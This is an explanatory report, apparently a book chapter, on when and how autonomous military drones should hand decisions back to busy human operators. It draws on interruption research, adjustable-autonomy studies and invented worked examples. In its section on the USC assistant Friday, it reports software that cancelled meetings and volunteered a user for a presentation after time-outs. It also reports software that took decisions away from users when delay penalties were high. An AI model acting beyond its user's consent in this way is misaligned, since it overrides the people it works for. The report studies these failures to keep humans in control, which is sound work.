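In the invented example, suppose the system scores workload from 0 to 100. It starts holding requests at 70 and releases them at 50.

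| Time (invented) | Operator's activity | Workload (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starting to prepare the engagement | 45 |
| 20 seconds | Preparing | 55 |
| 60 seconds | Engagement begins | 85 |
| 130 seconds | Engagement ends | 65 |
| 150 seconds | Finished checking the result | 45 |

At 20 seconds the score is still below 70, so a system that relied on it could start the 60-second handoff then, and the handoff would run 20 seconds into the engagement. A 5-second forecast would allow the same mistake. If the live score were 30 seconds out of date, the system could send a request during the first half-minute of the engagement.

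A model that uses the mission plan can predict the peak from the start. It can also predict that the operator will not be fully free until 150 seconds, leaving only 30 of the 60 seconds needed for the handoff. With a single threshold of 70, the system would release the request at 130 seconds, leaving 50 seconds. The lower release level gives the operator time to finish checking the result, but it leaves 20 fewer seconds for a handoff that was already short of time.

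The forecast therefore supports asking the early question about the boundary at 0 seconds, and the live score is needed only to confirm that the operator can spare 20 seconds for it.

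## Choosing between asking now, waiting and acting alone

The early question helps only if the operator answers it. Suppose the engagement begins at 60 seconds and the operator has still not told aircraft 2 what to do. The system can ask again at once, wait until the engagement ends, or decide by itself. To choose, it needs to compare the benefits and risks of each option on one scale.

Decision theory does this with expected value, the average result if the same situation came up many times. For a request to an operator, the calculation is:

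**value of asking = chance of an answer in time × quality of the answer − damage to the operator's current task − cost of delay**

Acting alone interrupts nobody and takes almost no time, so its value is just the expected quality of the machine's own decision. Asking is worthwhile only if the operator's answer is likely to be better by enough to outweigh the interruption, the delay and the risk that no answer comes.

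*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) applied this reasoning to email alerts at Microsoft. The software could not detect exactly what a user was doing, so it assigned a probability to each possible activity and used these to calculate the expected harm of interrupting. For example, if an interruption does 30 points of harm when an operator is firing and 5 when the operator is waiting for a target, and the probabilities of these activities are 80% and 20%, the expected harm is 25 points.

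Horvitz and colleagues measured the benefit of an alert against what would happen without one. People check their email anyway, so an alert saves only the time until the next check. Likewise, a request about a drone is worth little if the operator is about to look at that drone. They also found a reason to group messages, since one alert about two messages may disrupt the user less than two separate alerts. Two aircraft that each need a small decision could therefore justify a joint request when neither justifies its own.

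Recent interruptions also make the next one more burdensome. *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010) studies software that calls specialists to patients in a hospital emergency department. It uses Cheng's earlier model, which scores the burden of a question by how hard it is, how busy and willing the person is, and how recently others have interrupted them. A question of medium difficulty scores 10 points, or 12.5 if the person is busy. The effect of past questions fades by 10% per unit of time, so a medium question from ten units ago still adds about 3.5 points for a person of average willingness. Cheng suggested these values without deriving them from measurements, but the principle suits an operator with three aircraft, for whom the third request in a minute should need a better reason than the first.

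### Waiting up to a limit

Under bounded deferral, a system holds a message while the person is busy and delivers it when they become free or when a set time limit expires, whichever comes first. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) examined whether short limits would be long enough for office workers to become free. The study used computer logs from 113 Microsoft employees who had written rules defining when they were busy, based on the program in use and whether people were talking nearby. Over three working days, the 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within one or two minutes.

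They also examined a week of email for two of the employees. With a four-minute limit on deferral, the number of alerts arriving during busy spells would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. These are calculations from records, so they show how often deferral would have avoided an interruption but not whether the employees would have worked better.

The best limit depends on how fast the cost of delay grows. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, give the expected cost of a limit *t* as:

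**W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds**

Here *c* is the penalty for interrupting a busy person, *f(t)* is the penalty for delaying the message by *t*, and *g(t)* is the chance that the person is still busy then. The first part covers people who stay busy until the limit and incur both penalties. The integral covers people who become free earlier, at time *s*, and incur only the delay penalty.

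If a busy person has the same chance, λ, of becoming free in each second, waiting one more second has a chance λ of avoiding the interruption penalty *c*. The system should therefore keep waiting while the penalty for another second's delay is less than λ × *c*. With the office average of 43 seconds until a person becomes free and an invented interruption penalty of 30 points, that threshold is 30 ÷ 43, or about 0.7 points per second. If the delay penalty never reaches that rate, the system should wait until the person is free, however long it takes. If the delay penalty per second starts low and then climbs steeply, the best limit is usually the moment when it passes 0.7 points.

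Two features of military handbacks change this result. First, an engagement often has a roughly predictable end, so the operator's chance of becoming free changes over time. If the operator cannot be free before 130 seconds, a request at 100 seconds interrupts the engagement just as one at 60 seconds does, and leaves less time. The sensible choices are then to ask at once or wait for the engagement to end. Second, a handback needs notice, unlike an email. For aircraft 2, the system could wait only until 120 seconds, the latest safe request time, so it would still interrupt the engagement.

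### Time-outs that returned the decision to the software

Letting the machine decide once the limit expires avoids that interruption, but an office assistant built at the University of Southern California shows the risk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the assistant, Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for a research group. Each member's copy learned from that person's past choices which action to take and when to ask first.

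In the first version, Friday waited for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues gathered in the meeting room and wasted their time because an absent member had not told Friday whether to expect them. The developers then added a time-out, so that Friday acted by itself if the user did not answer within five minutes. This helped, but once the assistants ran around the clock, they made serious mistakes:

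- One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised wrongly from past examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- A third volunteered its user for a presentation that the user did not want to give, again after a time-out.
- A fourth delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The repeated delays followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly. Each delay did little harm, but the software did not count how much about four hours of delays would inconvenience everyone else. The time-outs failed for a different reason. Friday had asked because the user was better placed to decide, and that was still true after five minutes without a reply.

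### Planning several steps ahead

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the assistant should plan a whole sequence of steps before taking the first one. They call this a transfer-of-control strategy and write it in a short notation. *H* means that the human has the decision, *A* means the software agent has it, and a number in brackets is a time limit. H(5)A therefore means "ask the human, wait five minutes, then act". *D* is an action that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting, so HDA means "ask, postpone if there is no answer, then act".

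The model calculates a strategy's expected value from the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a response at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the price and benefit of buying time. The wait cost grows until a deadline and then stays level, because by then the harm is done. For H(T)A, the expected value is:

**∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (chance of no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]**

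*P(t)* is how likely the human is to answer at time *t*, *Q_H* and *Q_A* are the expected quality of the human's and the software's decisions, and *W* is the penalty for waiting. The first part covers answers that arrive before the limit. The second covers the case where no answer arrives in time, so the software decides and the penalty for waiting still applies.

Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. If an unanswered request has the same chance of being answered in every minute, 63% of desk answers arrive within a five-minute time-out, but only 8% of handheld answers do. The table below uses those averages and invented values of 100 points for the human's decision and 60 for the software's, with a penalty of 4 points per minute of waiting and no deadline.

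| Strategy | User at a desk | User with a handheld device |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once (A) | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then act (H(5)A) | 73 | 44 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | 80 | −140 |

The same time-out is better than acting at once for one user and worse for the other. Waiting indefinitely is best at the desk because the penalty for each further moment of waiting and the chance of an answer are both steady, so a wait that was worthwhile at the start remains worthwhile. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that the software should eventually take the decision back if that penalty rises as time passes, which is usual before a military deadline. With their own estimates, in which the total penalty grew ever faster, waiting indefinitely for a user in the office before a small meeting scored −277, compared with 14.8 for acting at once and 41.9 for asking before acting.

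Buying time sets the wait cost back to an earlier, lower point, for a price. If the software buys an amount of time *v* at time *b*, and someone decides at time *t*, the total cost is:

**W(b) + [W(t − v) − W(b − v)] + price**

The paper prints two versions of this formula. Its prose explanation and its list of equations for particular strategies agree with the version above, but the formula in the running text reverses the signs of the two terms in brackets. Suppose that indecision costs 2 points fifteen minutes before a meeting, 10 points at the starting time and 30 points fifteen minutes later. At the starting time the assistant postpones the meeting by fifteen minutes, which adds 5 points, and the user answers fifteen minutes later. The correct cost is 10 + (10 − 2) + 5 = 23, compared with 30 without the postponement. The reversed signs give 7, and the cost would keep falling the longer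 the user took to answer, so a system built on that formula would favour delay.

Giving the person more time to answer is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate. The extra time doesn't help if they are very unlikely to answer, and it is hardly needed if they are about to answer anyway.

### Results with the new plans

The developers rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, a method that calculates the best action in every situation from the probabilities of what may happen next. The process covered 2,800 situations for each meeting. An infinite penalty prevented Friday from postponing the same meeting a fourth time, and a high penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting led it to ask before cancelling.

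Between June and December 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings for about ten people. Most users had around half their meetings postponed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those postponements on their own. None repeated the earlier serious errors, and their typical mistake was asking a few minutes too early. These results from daily use are encouraging, but they come from comparing one version with the next in a single research group that included the developers. The new penalties and limits may also have contributed as much to the improvement as the planning method did.

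Planning did not always need such elaborate software. When choosing speakers, the costs and response times hardly changed from week to week, and three lines of code implementing "ask, then act" closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the full method. A drone designer might similarly work out the best strategy for each type of request before the mission and store it as a simple rule, as long as conditions stay close to those assumed.

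The experiments also showed that as the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose, Friday at first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. When the penalty was very high, it decided by itself rather than risk a slow answer, even though its judgement was poor. This should worry weapon designers, because a weapon that weighed delay the same way would take decisions away from people when time is shortest. Friday's developers let users override it with fixed rules, such as forbidding it to act without asking in the last five minutes before a meeting, and the method then found the best plan within those rules. Rules on what a weapon may do alone can limit its choices in the same way.

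If such a rule forbids the machine from deciding, a strategy cannot end with *A*. Jung proposes a different ending for hospitals, where the software contacts specialists one at a time. If none answers, it updates its estimates of who is available and how urgent the case is, then makes a new plan. This avoids a bad automatic decision, but time still passes while the case waits for a specialist.

### Decisions with only seconds left

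Friday's method divides time into steps. Long steps can miss the right moment to act, and very short steps create too many situations to calculate. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) treated time as continuous, so the best action could change at any instant. In its simulated city, six fire engines had to split up among fires before the fires spread.

In one model, a human takes 3 seconds on average to decide, the software takes half a second, and the human's decisions are usually better. Under these assumptions, it is best to give the human the decision if more than 3.9 seconds remain before the deadline. If the human still has it with 3.6 seconds left, the software should take it back. These limits apply only if the human starts thinking at once, so an operator who first has to leave another task would need a much earlier cut-off.

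The method also allowed for human mistakes. If the software expected the human's choice to do much worse than its own, it could spend time resolving the disagreement. When resolving it took 9 seconds on average, this was worth trying after a disputed software decision only if at least 14.8 seconds remained. In 50 simulated runs per condition, this approach saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision, but the advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The human was also simulated, with a fixed 50% chance that raising the disagreement was useful.

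### Operators who may step in unasked

An operator "on the loop" can also take control without a request. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) represents this with a likelihood of operator override, *p*, between 0 and 1. Switching carries a penalty of *h* for the human, for example in attention, and *a* for the machine.

Suppose the machine is in control, and leaving it there would cost the mission *G* more than human control would. The three options then compare as follows:

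| Option | Switching cost | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 | 0 |
| The human steps in unasked | h | p × G |
| Machine and human arrange a handback | h + a | G |

Stepping in unasked beats doing nothing when *G* is greater than *h/p*. An arranged handback beats stepping in when *G* is greater than *a/(1 − p)*. Stepping in can therefore be the best option only if the first figure is no larger than the second, which requires:

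**p ≥ h / (h + a)**

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the likelihood of override must be at least 0.6. If the human's switching cost rises to 0.8 because the operator is in the middle of another task, the threshold also rises to 0.8. A busy operator is probably also less likely to step in, so *p* falls as the threshold rises. Designers therefore have good reason to plan a request or a fallback behaviour rather than count on a busy operator to notice a problem and take over.

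Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set altitude. A second control program simulated the human, and they set its probability of overriding at 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end.

| Who controlled the drone | Total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Simulated human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
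| Human whenever the error passed a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Switching by the model | 40.5 | 1.8 |

The model's cost was 6% lower than the simulated human's and 11% lower than the machine's, but the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. The fixed limit did worst, which Banik and Hovakimyan attribute to unnecessary switches. But it switched only half as often as the model, so the timing of its switches is a more likely cause than their number.

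The whole descent lasted 3 seconds, about as long as an average driver needs just to respond to a takeover request, so the test checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about people. Banik and Hovakimyan leave measuring *p* in real operators to future work. They suggest estimating it from how often an operator has stepped in before, but an estimate from quiet missions would probably be too high for an engagement.

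### How long software should wait before acting

Under H(T)A, a machine gives its operator a few seconds to act and then does the task itself. *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams* (Goodman, 2016) studied how the length of that wait changes what people do. In a tablet game built for research, a spaceship appeared every two seconds, and the player drew it a route to its planet. If the player had not drawn a route after a set delay, the software drew a straight line, ignoring obstacles and bonuses. The player could redraw any route.

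In an earlier experiment with 36 people, the delay was 2 seconds. Players drew first routes for about 23 ships per game, compared with 126 when they played alone, and spent more effort correcting routes. Goodman had expected them to keep drawing and leave the software only the ships they could not get to. Players' scores rose by 39%. They needed 2.6 seconds per ship, so they could not have kept up alone.

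Goodman then simulated longer and shorter delays and tested five of them on 20 people.

| Delay before the software acted | Who drew the first routes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The software drew all of them |
| 2.6 seconds | The software drew about 86% |
| 5.6 seconds | Player and software drew similar numbers |
| 8.6 and 11.6 seconds | The player drew nearly all of them |

Scores fell by about 247 points for each extra second of delay up to 8.6 seconds, then levelled off. Players also reported a higher workload as the delay grew to 5.6 seconds. A few players preferred to work without the software and drew about half the routes themselves even with a delay of 2.6 seconds, but they too scored best at the two shortest delays.

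These results show a weakness in the strategy model, which treats the chance of a human response as a fixed input. Players learned how long the software would wait and changed their behaviour to suit it. As with the length of a warning, designers therefore need to measure response times with the time-out that the real system will use.

Acting almost at once gave the best scores, but players in the game could redraw a bad route, whereas an operator cannot take back a missile. Goodman also warned that very fast software may turn people into passive monitors who miss its errors, although the experiment did not measure situation awareness. The experiment also used only one rate of arrivals, and players would have needed less help with fewer ships.

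### The choice for aircraft 2

In the invented example, a correct and timely answer is worth 100 points and anything else is worth nothing. At 60 seconds the operator has still not answered the early question. If the aircraft acts alone, it turns back at the boundary and lets the vehicle go. It can also circle at the boundary from 180 to 240 seconds, so that an operator who receives the request at 130 seconds has 110 seconds to answer instead of 50.

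| Option (all values invented) | Expected value of the decision | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask during the engagement | 70 | 30 for disrupting the engagement | 40 |
| Act alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait and ask at 130 seconds | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Ask at 130 seconds and circle for 60 seconds | 95 | 10 for the risk of losing the vehicle | 85 |
| The same, but circling exposes the aircraft to fire | 95 | 30 | 65 |

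Circling is the best choice if it is safe. If it exposes the aircraft, waiting without circling scores 10 points higher. The two options score the same when the penalty for circling is 20 points.

Waiting to ask works better with a planned fallback. In the earlier invented trial, 16% of responses took longer than the 20 seconds available. If the system asks at 130 seconds and turns the aircraft back when it has no response by 150, each of those cases is worth 60 points instead of zero. This raises the value of waiting by about 10 points to about 85, the same as safe circling.

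Nobody has measured the inputs to this calculation in combat. They include how quickly operators answer during an engagement, how much a request disrupts the engagement, how often the machine's own decision would be right, how much harm a minute's delay does under enemy fire, and how likely a busy operator is to step in unasked. Office workers could say how much money they would pay to avoid an interruption, but a crew has no obvious way to compare a missed target, a lost drone and a dead civilian on a single scale.

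A designer can still find out which missing figures matter by varying each one to see whether the best option changes. Here, the harm to the engagement does not affect the choice, because asking during it would be worth only 70 points even if it did no harm, and waiting is worth 75. The machine's own judgement matters more, since acting alone is better than plain waiting if it is worth more than 75. Trials for aircraft 2 should therefore start by measuring how well the software decides at the boundary and how dangerous it is to circle there.

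## Making the request: warning, consent and display

The system chooses when to ask about aircraft 2, but the designer has to decide how the request reaches the operator. The request can cover the screen at once or wait in a corner until the operator opens it. The system can ask for the operator's agreement or transfer control without it. These choices affect how much the request disturbs the operator's current task and how soon the operator answers.

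### Four ways to interrupt

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) uses the example of an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents look for information that could affect its mission. With immediate interruption, an agent breaks in as soon as it finds something, and the operator has to stop steering and deal with it. With negotiated interruption, the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look. With mediated interruption, the agents report to another program, which decides when to interrupt the operator. With scheduled interruption, the agents may report only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

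To compare the methods, McFarlane had 36 people, mostly engineering students, play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. In each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 59 diplomats jumped, and the player had to bounce each one three times in different places. In the same trial, 80 small matching tasks also arrived, in which the player chose the coloured shape that matched another. Each matching task hid the game, which kept running. McFarlane intended the combination to resemble jobs such as tracking aircraft on an Aegis warship, where an operator follows many contacts while superiors interrupt with questions.

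In the immediate version, each matching task hid the game as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, a 0.15-second flash announced each task, and players pressed a key to open the waiting tasks or hide them again. The mediated version held tasks back, up to a limit, while many diplomats were falling. The scheduled version showed the waiting tasks every 25 seconds.

| What matters most | Best method | Worst method |
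|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the continuous task (the game) | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Dealing with interruptions promptly | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Dealing with every interruption | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Accuracy on the interrupting task | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Few switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

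McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best choice overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in promptness are critical. But immediate interruption can do serious harm. In a case that McFarlane cites, air traffic control interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's pre-flight checklist at Detroit with new taxi instructions and a warning about wind. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

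No method suited everyone. Seventeen of the 36 players liked negotiation best, but five liked it least. McFarlane also noticed, without testing it statistically, that players differed in when they chose to do the matching tasks. Some seemed to follow the hidden game in their heads and fit single tasks into its gaps. Others let the tasks pile up until the game went quiet, then did them all at once and lost track of the game. An operator who worked this way might leave requests from three aircraft until a lull and then miss the start of the next attack.

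The matching tasks took only a moment and had no individual deadlines, so players lost little by putting one off. A handback has a deadline, and the negotiated method was among the slowest. A designer could combine methods by letting the operator choose the moment while time is plentiful, then moving the request to the foreground at the latest safe request time. The mediated method depends on how well the software judges workload. McFarlane's version estimated workload only by counting falling diplomats, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform with better estimates. Operators would also have to supervise the program that chooses when to interrupt.

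### Warning the operator before the switch

Altmann and Trafton expected people to recover faster if they used the seconds after an alert to pick out a cue for the task they were leaving. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, found support for this with the Tower of London puzzle. People who could prepare lost less time when they returned, but they had more trouble retrieving their goal if the visual cues had changed. A system that hands over a drone should therefore avoid rearranging the operator's other displays. Contacts on a radar screen move anyway, so any marker the operator leaves should move with the contact it marks.

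Warnings also help when the task changes during the interruption. In *Effects of a Warning on Interruption Recovery in Dynamic Settings*, Labonté, Tremblay and Vachon (2016) interrupted people in a simulation of above-water warfare, with or without eight seconds' warning. Those who were warned made faster and more accurate decisions afterwards.

*Forewarning interruptions in dynamic settings* (2019) reports an experiment in the same kind of simulation that also recorded eye movements and pupil size. Scenarios had no interruption, an unexpected one, or one that followed a warning sound. The sound prompted a burst of effortful preparation. After the interruption, people who had heard the warning took in information and made decisions faster, with a lower mental load. According to the Chief Scientist of Québec's *Solutions for effective task resumption*, participants had been able to memorise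 the screen before leaving it.

A warning thus moves some of the work from after the interruption to before it. This helps if the operator has spare capacity beforehand, but a warning in the middle of an engagement adds work to the peak. In this kind of simulation, warnings offset only part of the harm from interruptions, although participants tend to regard them as effective. Designers should therefore judge a warning by operators' performance rather than their opinion of it.

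In all these experiments, people returned to the task they had left. In a handback the operator also has to prepare for a new task, so the warning should identify the aircraft and the kind of help it needs. No experiment described here tested such a warning.

### Army aviators with and without a choice

Vogl and colleagues tested whether it matters if a person agrees to a handoff, and how much the display should show about the automation. In their study, 24 qualified Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flying hours, did four tasks at once (tracking, warning lights, radio calls and fuel) on a desktop simulation much like the one in Rowan's study. Software could take over any of these tasks and did them about as well as a novice or slightly better.

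The software estimated workload from IMPRINT scores and acted when the estimate rose above an upper limit or fell below a lower one. In voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the software and green to suggest taking one back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In forced sessions, the software moved tasks in both directions by itself, and the aviators could not switch any tasks.

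In half the sessions, the aviators also had a fuller display that showed the estimated workload and the limits and let them adjust some of the software's choices. In the other half, they saw only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. The simulation froze at intervals for questions on the three levels of situation awareness.

| Average score (higher is better, except workload) | Sparse display, forced | Sparse display, voluntary | Fuller display, forced | Fuller display, voluntary |
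|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception questions (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio calls | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Voluntary handoffs had a large effect on situation awareness overall (p < .001, η² = .58, where η² is roughly the share of the variation in scores that the condition accounts for). Most of the benefit was in comprehension. One sample comprehension question asked which tasks the software had run during the previous round, which people can easily remember if they operate the switches themselves. The benefit may therefore be narrower than it appears, but it is still useful because people do not always notice a change of control,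 as Rowan found. The aviators' perception scores were significantly lower with voluntary handoffs, a drawback that Vogl and colleagues hardly discuss.

Trust improved as well (p = .002, η² = .34), although the aviators' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly. The evidence comes mainly from where they looked, because Vogl and colleagues interpret less checking as more trust. While the software managed the fuel, the aviators spent 18% to 33% of their viewing time checking it in forced sessions and 12% to 14% in voluntary ones.

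The findings on displays are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude from a combination of ten measures that the fuller display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35). Only two of those measures, multitasking efficiency and responses to the warning lights, differed significantly between displays when tested separately, and the reported averages for both are better with the fuller display. They also state that the sparse display helped people predict what would happen next, but their averages show the opposite. The conclusions and the averages cannot both be right, so the study gives little reason to prefer either display.

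The frigate simulation offers better evidence for keeping displays simple, since an extra timeline or table slowed students' recovery from interruptions. A short request that the operator can expand for more detail is a reasonable compromise, and Vogl and colleagues also recommend showing explanations on demand.

The study's evidence on handbacks is also limited because the software returned tasks only when estimated workload was low, so no aviator had to take one back during a peak or before a deadline. The timing rule was the same in every session, so the study could not compare different times for handing over. The awareness scores cover whole sessions and combine tasks given away with tasks taken back. Aviators had no control over the switches in forced sessions, so the benefit of voluntary sessions may come from having that control rather than from being asked for consent. The study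 also used a simple desktop simulation, without the danger and motion of real flight.

### When to ask for consent

Supporters of consent argue that people who agree to a handoff can anticipate it and update their understanding before it happens. Vogl and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sudden transfers disrupted communication, and in which forced handoffs of uncrewed aircraft raised operators' workload and reduced their trust. Critics reply that each request for permission adds a decision, often when the operator has least time to make it. A forced handoff spares the operator that decision and still works if the operator is overwhelmed or unconscious.

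In the aviator study, the suggestions to give tasks away came when estimated workload was high, yet voluntary handoffs did not significantly change workload overall (p = .205). Agreeing to give up a familiar task with one switch may therefore add little workload. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021) also made consent easy, using a firefighting game with 20 participants, most or all of them military officers. A hidden person played the automation. In its most advanced version, it asked permission to refill more fire engines, and the participant only had to type "y". Participants handed over more tasks once they could put several into one message, but their rated workload stayed the same. Every participant used the versions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change.

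Much of the disagreement over forced handoffs depends on whether the machine is taking over a task or handing one back. A forced takeover spares a busy operator a decision and some work, but a forced handback does not, because the operator still has to understand the situation and act. The case for forced handoffs therefore supports takeovers much more than handbacks.

Asking for consent is the better default when the operator has time to answer, the machine can safely continue in the meantime, and the operator may know something the software does not. Aircraft 2 meets all three conditions at 0 seconds. It meets the third because its operator can judge whether headquarters is likely to let it cross the boundary.

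A forced takeover by the machine is defensible when a person could not respond in time, the machine does the task reliably and the operator can reverse the change. Vogl and colleagues give collision avoidance and loss of control as examples, and want the system to explain the change and give the operator a quick way to take back control. Launching decoys against an incoming missile meets these conditions reasonably well, but firing a missile does not, because nobody can reverse it.

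A forced handback is defensible only if the machine can no longer do the task and has no safe fallback. Even then, the system should keep signalling until the operator confirms control.

### What a request should contain

An operator who receives a request in the middle of another task has to learn what the system needs, how long there is to answer, and what will happen without an answer. Knowing what will happen lets the operator judge whether to answer at all. An operator under attack can ignore the request if the aircraft will circle safely, but probably not if it will fly into a hillside.

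The wording should also match the operator's level of thinking. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, illustrate this with a future air traffic control system that resolves conflicts between aircraft automatically. When two aircraft are going to come too close together, the shortest solution is to turn one of them right, but that would bring it nearer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. If the system prompts the controller to choose between left and right, the controller has to examine the traffic to find out what the choice involves.

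A better question would be whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the border than usual, with a note that the software has found no conflicting traffic there. The controller then only has to decide whether to seek an exception from the neighbouring sector.

Similarly, aircraft 2 should ask its operator whether the vehicle justifies a request to cross the boundary, rather than for a new heading.

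Nylin and colleagues also propose that the software present a question only within a certain window before it needs the answer, because an early question may turn out to be unnecessary. The window closes a fixed time before the deadline, so controllers always know the minimum time they will have. Within the window, the software uses an estimate of workload to pick the moment. If it finds no suitable moment, it adopts its second-best solution without asking. In the example, that solution is a left turn and a slightly longer flight.

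This is a design concept that was worked through with one scripted scenario and not tested with controllers. It covers only cases where a missed question reduces only efficiency, and leaves safety problems to alarms and back-up systems. A fixed minimum answering time still suits handbacks, since operators who know they always have at least 30 seconds can finish a sentence on the radio before looking.

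### Agreements made before the mission

Consent is most burdensome to give in the middle of a mission, so one remedy is to obtain it earlier. *A Design Pattern for Working Agreements in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people and machines settle their division of work in advance. Nylin and colleagues describe a working agreement as specifying who does each task under different conditions and the transition points at which tasks change hands. The rules that commanders set for Aegis serve a similar purpose.

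For the unit in the example, an agreement could include entries like these.

| Condition (invented) | What the operator and the system have agreed |
|---|---|
| An aircraft will reach its boundary within three minutes | The system asks one question if the operator is free, and otherwise waits |
| The operator is in an engagement | The aircraft keep control of themselves |
| An aircraft reaches its boundary with no answer | It circles for up to 60 seconds if no threat is near, then turns back |
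| The operator's engagement ends | The system may present waiting requests, the most urgent first |

With such an agreement, the operator consents once, with time to think and ask about unusual cases. The system can then act during the mission without surprising the operator or asking again. The operator also knows roughly when to expect requests, which provides some of the predictability of scheduled interruption without fixing the times.

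Planners cannot foresee every situation when they write an agreement, and an operator may forget what it allows, as may have happened with the automatic mode in the second Patriot shootdown. The display should therefore show which agreement is in force and when a transition point is about to change who controls something. The operator should also be able to suspend an entry in the agreement with a single action, because situations that the agreement does not fit are likely to arise when the operator is busy.

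### The request from aircraft 2

In the invented example, the operator did not answer the early question, and the best remaining option was to ask at 130 seconds and let the aircraft circle at the boundary until 240 seconds. Suppose the system gives an eight-second warning first. At 130 seconds a tone sounds and a marker appears beside aircraft 2, and the full request follows at 138 seconds.

| Part of the request | Text on the display (invented) |
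|---|---|
| Situation | Aircraft 2 is following the vehicle and will reach its boundary in 42 seconds |
| What it needs | Take control and seek permission to follow, or let the vehicle go |
| By when | Answer within 72 seconds |
| Without an answer | Aircraft 2 will circle at the boundary, then turn back |

The 72-second response window ends at the 210-second mark, which leaves the operator 30 seconds to regain situation awareness before the 240-second mark. In the earlier invented trial, only about one response in a thousand took longer than 72 seconds. Operators can use the warning to note how far they have got in checking the engagement's result. An operator who finishes that check first, at 150 seconds, still has 60 seconds to answer. Negotiated interruption therefore works here, and the request can stay at the side of the screen until the operator opens it.

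If enemy fire makes circling too dangerous, the operator must respond by 150 seconds and be in control at 180. Giving the same eight-second warning first would leave the operator only 12 seconds to respond and raise the share of late responses from 16% to about 43%, assuming that nobody begins to answer during the warning. In this case, the system should skip the warning and put the request in the foreground as soon as the engagement ends.

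## Planning for requests that cannot wait

So far, aircraft 2 could always carry on until its operator was free. Suppose instead that the vehicle speeds up while the operator is firing. At 80 seconds in the invented example, the software predicts that the aircraft will reach its boundary at 125 seconds, five seconds before the engagement ends. An enemy gun makes it too dangerous for the aircraft to circle there. A handback needs 60 seconds, so the software would have had to request it by 65 seconds, 15 seconds before it predicted the problem.

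There is no good time to make this request, so the designer has to decide before the mission what the system will do. It can hold position or withdraw, ask someone else, use an answer it already has, interrupt the engagement, or act unless someone objects.

### Holding position or withdrawing

Fallback behaviour is what a system does safely by itself until an operator answers. A ground robot can stop, and an aircraft can circle or fly home. Holding position works only if the machine can do it until the operator is free. It fails when fuel runs low, the enemy can reach the machine, or the machine has lost the sensor it needs to stay in place.

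Operators can forget a machine that is holding position safely. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people at MIT each supervised four simulated armed aircraft. An aircraft that reached a target circled over it until the operator acted, with no time limit. One overloaded operator left an aircraft circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets. Another took nearly five minutes to notice that an aircraft had stopped following its plan. Such delays, in which the operator did not realise that an aircraft needed attention, made up 63% of all waiting time in the calmer of two sessions and 72% in the busier one.

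A hold needs a time limit and a next step, which is usually to withdraw. Withdrawing gives up the task, though, and an enemy who learns that jamming sends a drone home has an easy way to get rid of it.

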